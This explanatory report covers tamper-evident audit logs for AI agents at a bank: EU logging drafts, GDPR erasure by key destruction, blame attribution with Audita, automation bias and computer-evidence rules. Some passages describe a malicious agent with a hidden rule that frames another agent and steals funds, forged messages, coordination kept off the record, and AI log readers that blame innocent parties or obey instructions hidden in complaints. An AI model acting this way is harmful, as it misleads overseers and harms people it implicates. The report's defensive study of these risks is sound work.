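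Most of the draft's examples of events are technical, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy or processor load. However, CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A provider could therefore log an approval that never arrived, which would otherwise leave no record.

The draft also requires the provider to keep logs of a dangerous situation that could cause irreversible harm until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, if an agent that triages emergency calls gave a patient's call too low a priority, doctors might take more than six months to establish that the delay had caused the patient's death.

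prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, although Help Net Security describes it as covering human oversight too. Human oversight has its own draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A provider that wants its log to show how people supervised an agent will probably need to read both drafts.

### An outdated sentence in the Agent Audit Trail draft

The March 2026 version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail states that, under Article 12(2), logging capabilities "shall conform to recognized standards or common specifications". The adopted Article 12 does not include this requirement. Almost the same words appeared in Article 12(1) of the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the legislators removed them before adopting the Act. Sharif's sentence probably comes from the proposal, although Agent Audit Trail quotes the adopted wording on automatic recording just before it.

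Sharif also places the six-month minimum in Article 12, although it comes from Articles 19 and 26. The draft's list of legal requirements includes recording the period of each use but omits that this applies only to remote biometric identification.

A bank can design its own log format, but it would then have to show, without the benefit of a presumption, that its logs serve the three purposes. A bank that relied on the draft might wrongly conclude that it had to adopt a recognised format.

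## How can permanent logs respect privacy and erasure?

The AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. It also lets people demand erasure in some circumstances. Suppose the customer in the refund case lives in the EU and wrote in the complaint that a hospital stay had caused the overdraft. That sentence went into the agent's prompt, so a full audit trail contains it. The trail may also contain the bank's confidential rules for spotting fraud and a minute-by-minute account of what two employees did that afternoon.

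The bank could delete the sentence from an ordinary database, but in a hash chain, deleting it changes the record's hash, and the auditor's check fails just as it would after tampering.

### Keep the content outside the log

The usual answer is to keep the content out of the chain from the start. For each record, the logging service would do the following:

1. Generate a random encryption key *k* and a second random value *r*.
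2. Compute a hash of the content together with the random value: *c* = H(*r*, content).
3. Encrypt the content and *r* with *k*, and save the result in a separate content store.
4. Write *c* into the log, along with the record number, the time and the type of action. The hash chain covers only this short record.
5. Save *k* in a key store that few people can use.

When the content must be erased, the bank destroys *k* and deletes the encrypted content. The log record does not change, so every hash still matches.

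Destroying the key matters because copies of the encrypted content may survive in backups or in write-once storage, where the bank can't delete them yet. The bank must destroy every copy of the key, but this is easier than deleting every copy of the content because keys are small and can stay in one or two places. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts that destroying a key makes data unreadable. Under its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), however, this lasts only until someone breaks the encryption, and it fails if the key has already leaked. The bank should therefore delete the encrypted copies too whenever it can.

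The bank could instead use one key per customer, which would let it erase everything about a customer at once. But then it couldn't destroy an old prompt while keeping the payment details. Separate keys for the prompt, the payment and the approval are more work, but they let each expire on its own date.

### What is left of the refund

If the bank destroys the keys for request 4471 after some years, the log still holds the short records, which list each employee under a fixed pseudonym.

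| Auditor's question | Can the auditor still answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the records since? | Yes, with a saved hash |
| Did the approval come before the payment? | Yes, from the times |
| Did different people request and approve the refund? | Yes, from the pseudonyms |
| How much did the bank pay, and to which account? | No |
| Did the rule for refunds above $25 apply? | No, because the amount is gone |
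| What reason did the approver see? | No |
| Is a copy of the approval that the payment company kept genuine? | Only if the company also kept *r* |

The bank could log the result of each rule check, such as "complied with refund-policy-12", when it runs the check. A later auditor could then read the result but not repeat the check.

The short records may still identify the customer. If the payment system lists request 4471 next to a name, anyone with access to both systems can connect the record to that person. The bank therefore has to remove the link everywhere, including in any central index of identifiers. The EDPB describes the result as an "anonymised transaction" that has lost its meaning but still lets people verify the records around it.

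### Why a plain hash is not enough

Without *r*, anyone who obtained the log could hash likely contents and compare the results with *c*. This works whenever there are few enough possibilities to try. *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019), a joint paper by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of mobile numbers. Spain's largest operator had fewer than 20 million lines, so a desktop computer calculating over a million hashes a second could try every number in under 20 seconds.

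National identity numbers are longer but hardly safer. Poland's have eleven digits, which allows at most 100 billion combinations. Figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) imply that one gaming graphics card of that period could calculate 5.7 billion hashes a second:

100 billion / 5.7 billion per second ≈ 18 seconds

Hashed names are even easier to guess. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) estimates that fewer than 400,000 surnames are in use in Australia, and its researchers reversed the hash of a volunteer's name in a live demonstration. Refund details can be just as predictable, and someone who suspects that account 8812 received $35 may need only one guess to confirm it. The March 2026 version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail stores plain hashes of tool arguments, so it is open to this kind of guessing.

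If *r* is 256 random bits, the attacker must also guess *r*. A million of those graphics cards would need about 6 × 10⁵³ years to try every value.

The random value *r* has to stay secret. Websites also add a random value, called a salt, to passwords before hashing them, but *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) explains that they store it next to the hash. A salt stops attackers from reusing old guesses, but an attacker who can read it can still try every identity number. Each record also needs its own *r*. Otherwise, records with the same content would have the same hash, which would reveal that a customer had come back.

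### Deletion markers

An auditor who finds a record without its content needs to know whether the bank deleted the content on schedule or someone destroyed evidence. A deletion marker is an entry that gives the date and reason for a deletion.

Sharif replaces the deleted record with a marker called a tombstone. The tombstone keeps the original record's number, time and link to the previous record, and adds when and why the record was deleted. Because the content has changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The tombstone therefore includes the original record's hash, so that the checking software accepts the mismatch.

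A dishonest administrator could exploit this to replace an embarrassing record and blame a privacy request, because the next record confirms the original hash but not the text of the tombstone. The tombstone also sets the outcome to "success", even if the original record showed that the gateway had refused a refund. Sharif's claim that a tombstone removes all personal data is too strong, because someone might be able to guess the original record from the stored hash.

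A bank that keeps content outside the log doesn't need to replace anything. It can add the marker as a new record at the end:

```
{
  "record_id": "4471-9",
  "time": "2033-12-06T09:00:00Z",
  "action": "content_erased",
  "target": "4471-4",
  "reason": "retention period ended",
  "authorised_by": ["person-12", "person-85"]
}
```

The chain then protects the erasure marker like any other record. Requiring two people to authorise each erasure makes abuse harder, and the key store should block the destruction of keys still needed for an investigation. Auditors should investigate a spike in erasures, such as three hundred markers in the week before an audit.

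### What European authorities expect

The EDPB adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines in July 2026. Parts of them don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, though the EDPB suggests the same protective measures could still be useful. The guidelines matter most to a bank that writes to a shared or public blockchain.

The EDPB still considers data personal after it has been hashed or encrypted, even when the hash includes a secret value. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for noncompliance. If nobody planned for deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole blockchain. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) lists as a misinterpretation some respondents' view that a blockchain's permanence takes priority over the GDPR.

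The EDPB advises against putting plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, but it also says that an organisation that has to store something there should use a proof of existence, such as a keyed hash, and keep the data elsewhere. The EDPB therefore seems to treat a keyed hash as a fallback rather than a method it approves in general.

The EDPB also mentions cryptographic commitments, which resemble hashes with a secret value. In the "perfectly hiding" kind, every possible content fits the same commitment, so even a far more powerful computer couldn't recover the original after the bank destroyed the secret. But the bank could use such a computer to pass off different content as the original. Since an audit trail has to guard against the bank too, an ordinary hash with a secret value seems the better choice for refunds.

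The guidelines don't discuss Merkle roots. An outsider can learn practically nothing about any customer from a root that covers a hundred records, each with its own secret value, so posting one root is much less risky than posting a hash for every refund.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who has them. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a pseudonym may be personal data for the bank, which can look up the employee, and anonymous for an outside witness that can't. It becomes personal for the witness too if the witness is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the employee. These guidelines are a draft, with consultation ending on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The legal definition could also change. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines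 on anonymisation*, the EDPB opposed a proposal to write elements of this approach into the GDPR.

### Records that the law requires

The right to erasure has exceptions. Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets an organisation keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. EU anti-money-laundering law, for example, requires banks to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves, so the customer can't have payment records erased during that time.

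The exception covers only data that the law requires the bank to keep. The bank must keep the record of the $35 payment, but it would struggle to justify keeping the sentence about the hospital for as long. With separate keys, it could destroy the prompt and keep the payment record. A retention rule from outside the EU doesn't by itself trigger the exception for legal duties, so an international bank may face conflicting demands.

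The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct wrong data while the original stays visible. The bank could correct a mistaken "bank error" entry this way.

### Opening three records out of a thousand

Encryption also lets a bank show an auditor part of a log. In the Flight Recorder's design, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in two steps:

batch key = KDF(master key, batch number)

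record key = KDF(batch key, record number)

A key derivation function (KDF) computes a new key from an old one and is practically impossible to run backwards. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives only the keys to those three and can't read the other 997. The auditor decrypts the three records, compares their contents with the hashes in the log and uses Merkle proofs to confirm that the log includes them. The auditor, not the bank, should choose the records, and can do so from the tool names and times, which the log doesn't encrypt.

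Anyone with the batch key can compute the key to every record in the batch, usually 100 records. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore protects the other records only in a cooperative audit. A court that ordered the bank to hand over the batch key could read everything in the batch.

These derived keys also make erasure harder. Destroying a record key does not erase the record, because the bank can recompute that key from the batch key, and the batch key from the master key. The bank would have to delete every copy of the encrypted content instead.

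Independent random keys avoid the problem and take little storage. At 32 bytes a key, a bank with 80,000 records a day would need less than a gigabyte a year. The Flight Recorder also hashes the unencrypted content, so the bank should include a secret random value in any predictable content.

### Employees under constant recording

Employees appear in the log far more often than customers, who appear only when they complain. The times that show whether employee 3140 approved forty refunds in a minute also show the employee's usual pace and breaks. The EDPB gives a similar example of a taxi company that collects location data to plan better routes. The data also reveal drivers' performance and breaks, so they count as data about the drivers. If a manager used the refund log to set speed targets, employees might start approving refunds without reading them, which is the behavior the times were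 meant to reveal.

Employees can also object that prompts are more revealing than finished work, because they contain first drafts, mistakes and questions someone might not want to ask a colleague. An employee who expects the boss to read them may turn to a private chatbot, leaving a gap in the bank's audit trail. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, because consent is valid under the GDPR only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and employees rarely can.

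But complete records can also protect employees. The subpostmasters whom the Post Office wrongly prosecuted needed a better log of what Fujitsu's staff had done, and access to it. If the bank accuses an employee of sending money to a friend, the employee should be able to see the records of the agent that acted under their name.

European law already limits monitoring at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his private messages, because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has a say before their employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

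For the refund log, the bank could agree with its employees on safeguards like these:

- Investigators may use the log for security, compliance and disputes, but managers may not use it to rank employees or set speed targets.
- The log contains pseudonyms, and only a few people can look up the names.
- Opening a prompt or an approval requires a case number and a second person's permission.
- The key store records who opened which content, when and for which case, and employees' representatives can inspect that list.

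The last safeguard works well with encryption because nobody can read the content without first getting a key. But the key store can't record whether someone who opened a prompt then copied it or showed it to a manager. It also records nothing when a manager works out an employee's speed from the unencrypted timestamps, so the bank has to restrict access to the log as well as to the keys.

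## What can a sound record prove about responsibility?

Suppose the refund for request 4471 broke the bank's rule of one goodwill refund a year, because the customer had already received one in June. Refund-agent-17 told policy-agent-03 that there had been no earlier refunds, policy-agent-03 replied that the policy allowed the payment, and employee 3140 approved it. The log is complete, and its hashes match the root that the payment company saved. An investigator who wants to hold someone responsible still has to establish four separate claims.

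| Claim | What it means for the refund | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Nobody has edited refund-agent-17's message since the bank logged it | Hashes and a saved root |
| Its content was true when written | The customer had received no earlier refund | The account history, which shows that this is false |
| An action caused the harm | Without the false message, the bank would not have paid | A comparison with what would otherwise have happened |
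| A person or firm is to blame | Someone failed in a duty, and the failure mattered | The bank's rules, and what each person could have known |

Cryptography can show only that the record is unaltered. Here it proves that the log still contains the false message exactly as the bank first recorded it. Horizon's wrong figures would have passed the same check.

The investigator needs a second source to find out whether an entry is true. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log would look normal, and only another nearby station or a satellite image would expose the error.

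### What would have happened otherwise?

Investigators usually look for a cause by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one step had been different. Lawyers call this the but-for test. At least three steps in the refund meet this test, so it does not identify a single culprit. The payment system would have rejected the payment without employee 3140's approval. The employee would not have seen the request if it had failed the policy check. The request would probably have failed that check if refund-agent-17 had reported the June refund.

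The test goes wrong when either of two steps would have been enough. Suppose two agents check the policy, one "yes" is sufficient, and both wrongly say yes. Changing either answer alone would not have stopped the payment, so the test clears both agents. For their audit system, Audita, Du and Chen use a definition that looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other steps fixed:

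responsibility = 1 / (steps changed + other steps held fixed)

Both answers have to change, so each agent scores 1/2. In the original refund, changing any one of the three steps is enough, so each scores 1. The scores are not shares of the blame and needn't add up to 1.

The investigator can be certain how the payment system would have behaved, because it is fixed software. An agent, however, may choose differently from one run to the next. The investigator could rerun the refund 20 times with the false message and 20 times with a true one, using a dummy payment system. Suppose the refund goes out in 19 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second:

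19/20 − 3/20 = 0.8

The false message made the refund far more likely. But the refund sometimes went out in reruns without the message, so the investigator can't be sure that this particular refund depended on it. Reruns also need the same documents and the same model version, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

### From PeerReview to Audita

PeerReview avoids this difficulty by assuming that a correctly working computer always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Each computer in a network logs the messages it sends and receives. Any other computer can request the log, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software and compare the results. A mismatch proves a fault, and a computer that followed the rules can always disprove a false accusation. The method can't catch behaviour that the rules allow but their designers didn't want.

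Audita aims to give AI agents a similar defence. Applied to the refund, it would work like this:

1. Every signed message cites the messages that its sender acted on, so policy-agent-03's answer cites the false statement from refund-agent-17.
2. The bank defines the harm, here a second goodwill refund within a year, and Audita collects the verified messages that led to it.
3. Audita discards commands that had no effect on the outcome, such as the blocked "bank error" attempt.
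4. It scores the remaining steps with the formula above and reruns events to check each cause.
5. It compares each participant's conduct with duties that the bank registered in advance. It blames only those who broke a duty and whose conduct contributed to the harm.

The last step protects an agent that someone deliberately tries to frame. A malicious agent could follow the secret rule "if policy-agent-03 says yes, send the money to a thief; otherwise behave". Policy-agent-03's honest answer would then be a cause of the theft, and no log could rule it out as one. Du and Chen prove that Audita would still not blame policy-agent-03, because it blames an agent only if that agent's own verified conduct contains a breach. In 600 simulated attacks by insiders with valid keys, the framed agent's causal score rose to 1 every time, but Audita never blamed it.

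Audita would also clear policy-agent-03 if it had followed all its duties but misread the policy. The researchers prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no set of duties of this kind can both clear every agent that complied and catch every harmful error.

The findings also depend heavily on who writes the duties. When the researchers changed the standard of conduct but not the causes, the finding of blame changed in about 70% of cases. A bank could therefore protect itself from blame by registering a duty for approvers to catch every mistake.

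### How well Audita performed

The researchers first tested Audita on teams of AI agents that solved school maths problems, some with planted faults. They then tested it on simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. The table gives the average distance between the reported and the true responsibility scores, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Maths problems | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
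| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, which average each participant's contribution over many combinations | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| A language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The perfect score shows only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility correctly, because the "true" scores follow the same definition. It doesn't show that a court would agree with that definition. The maths problems are a harder test. The single-culprit approach did badly on them because, in 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the error shared responsibility with the agent that had to combine the answers.

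When the researchers removed signatures and forged messages, the forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect when signatures were in place.

Audita's guarantees also assume that investigators can rerun the agents exactly and that participants influence each other only through recorded messages. An exact rerun is rarely possible for a model that the bank rents, so Audita can offer only statistical support in those cases. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita failed to attribute about 16% of the responsibility, but it didn't assign that share to anyone innocent.

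A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of 184 old logs that nobody could rerun, while language models scored between 41% and 51%. Audita would therefore have no advantage on most existing logs. It is also impossible to repeat employee 3140's decision with a clearer screen to see whether it would have been different.

### What does an approval prove?

A signature from employee 3140's phone is good evidence that the employee approved the payment, but not that they understood it. People tend to trust a computer's advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid were better at monitoring. A 2010 review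 by Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. A message on the approval screen such as "policy check passed" could easily have the same effect.

The person nearest to a failure may take the blame for it, despite having had little control over the technology involved. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Blaming only the pilots leaves out how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of what the plane was doing.

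A good audit trail could make this worse, because the refund's record includes Employee 3140's name, a time and a signature, but doesn't mention the manager who expected sixty approvals an hour.

The reply is that a record of what the approver saw, and for how long, makes the approval testable. Viewing time alone is weak evidence, because employees can learn to wait ten seconds before they click. A better test is to mix in fake refunds that visibly break the rules. Suppose employee 3140 approves 99% of proper refunds and 96% of improper ones:

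0.99 / 0.96 ≈ 1.03

An approval then raises the odds that a refund is proper by only 3%, so it is very weak evidence. If the employee approved only 20% of improper refunds, an approval would make those odds about five times higher.

The recorded screen can also clear the approver. If the screen showed "policy check passed" and no earlier refunds, employee 3140 could not have found the June refund by reading more carefully. The investigator should then ask who designed the screen and who set the pace of work. This reply seems right, provided the bank uses the recordings to test its process and not just to discipline approvers.

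### Certified records in US courts

In US federal courts, a company can authenticate an electronic record without calling a witness. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify that a record came from a system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, noted in May that certification under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. The bank could therefore certify its refund log, and employee 3140 could still argue that the agents' entries were wrong.

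The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, but allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases.

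This rule would probably cover a report in which Audita or a language model concluded that refund-agent-17 had caused the loss, but not the payment system's entry for $35. Under the draft note, courts should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A bank with a good audit trail would find those questions easier to answer.

Critics disagree about whether the rule is too broad or too narrow. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a lawyers' association feared that the earlier draft would cover routine evidence such as location data, while others objected that it covered only output that a party admits came from AI. Some also worried that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at hearings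 in October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. A unified audit trail would raise the same problem because it mixes the two.

Under a separate draft on fabricated evidence, a party that calls a log an AI-made fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, and a root saved by an outsider would help. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a claim of this kind.

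Neither draft is close to becoming law. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

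Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that the other side must then prove the record reliable. But even a little evidence can be hard to get. If the bank accused employee 3140 of fraud based on its log, the employee would have to find a fault in software that only the bank and its suppliers could inspect.

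Between January and April 2025, after the Horizon scandal, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the law on computer evidence. It was concerned that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records two attempts by Baroness Chakrabarti to change the law. In February, she proposed bringing back section 69. Her March proposal would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

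Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment, so the presumption stayed in place. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had understood from the minister that the government would change the rules of criminal procedure instead. According to Hansard, Arbuthnot also pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter tests for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

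The March version looks like the best of these options, because it would require proof only when there was a real dispute. It would not by itself enable people to challenge a system they cannot access, a problem Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate. A defendant like employee 3140 would need the bank's error reports and software change history as well as the refund log.

### Who reads the logs?

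Someone also has to notice that there is something to investigate. If forty copies of the refund agent each write 100 entries an hour, and a person needs ten seconds to read one, an hour of activity takes about eleven hours to read. Reading a random sample saves time but misses rare problems. Suppose 20 of a day's 10,000 refunds are improper and a reviewer checks 1% of them:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing at least one improper refund that day. An AI system could read every entry and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If it caught 90% of the improper refunds and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 118, 18 of them improper. Most flags would be false alarms, but a person could check 118 refunds much more easily than 10,000.

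British police face the same problem on a larger scale. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says fraud cases average over four million documents each and describes plans for AI to sort and summarise them. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that a system searching for words such as "fraud" could miss a harmless-looking email that helps the defence. The defence may then be unable to find out why the software treated the email as irrelevant.

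AI readers may also blame someone when nobody is at fault. Nobody was to blame in 300 of Du and Chen's simulated accidents. The language models named someone in every run, although the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita named nobody. The main model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But a bank should still test its own AI reader on harmless cases before relying on an accusation.

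An AI reader might also follow an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint, and a reader built on the same model as the refund agent might make the same mistakes. The bank should use a different model, give it no power to change records or send money, and log its version, its instructions and the entries it dismissed. People should still check a random sample of those entries, along with planted improper refunds like those used to test employee 3140.
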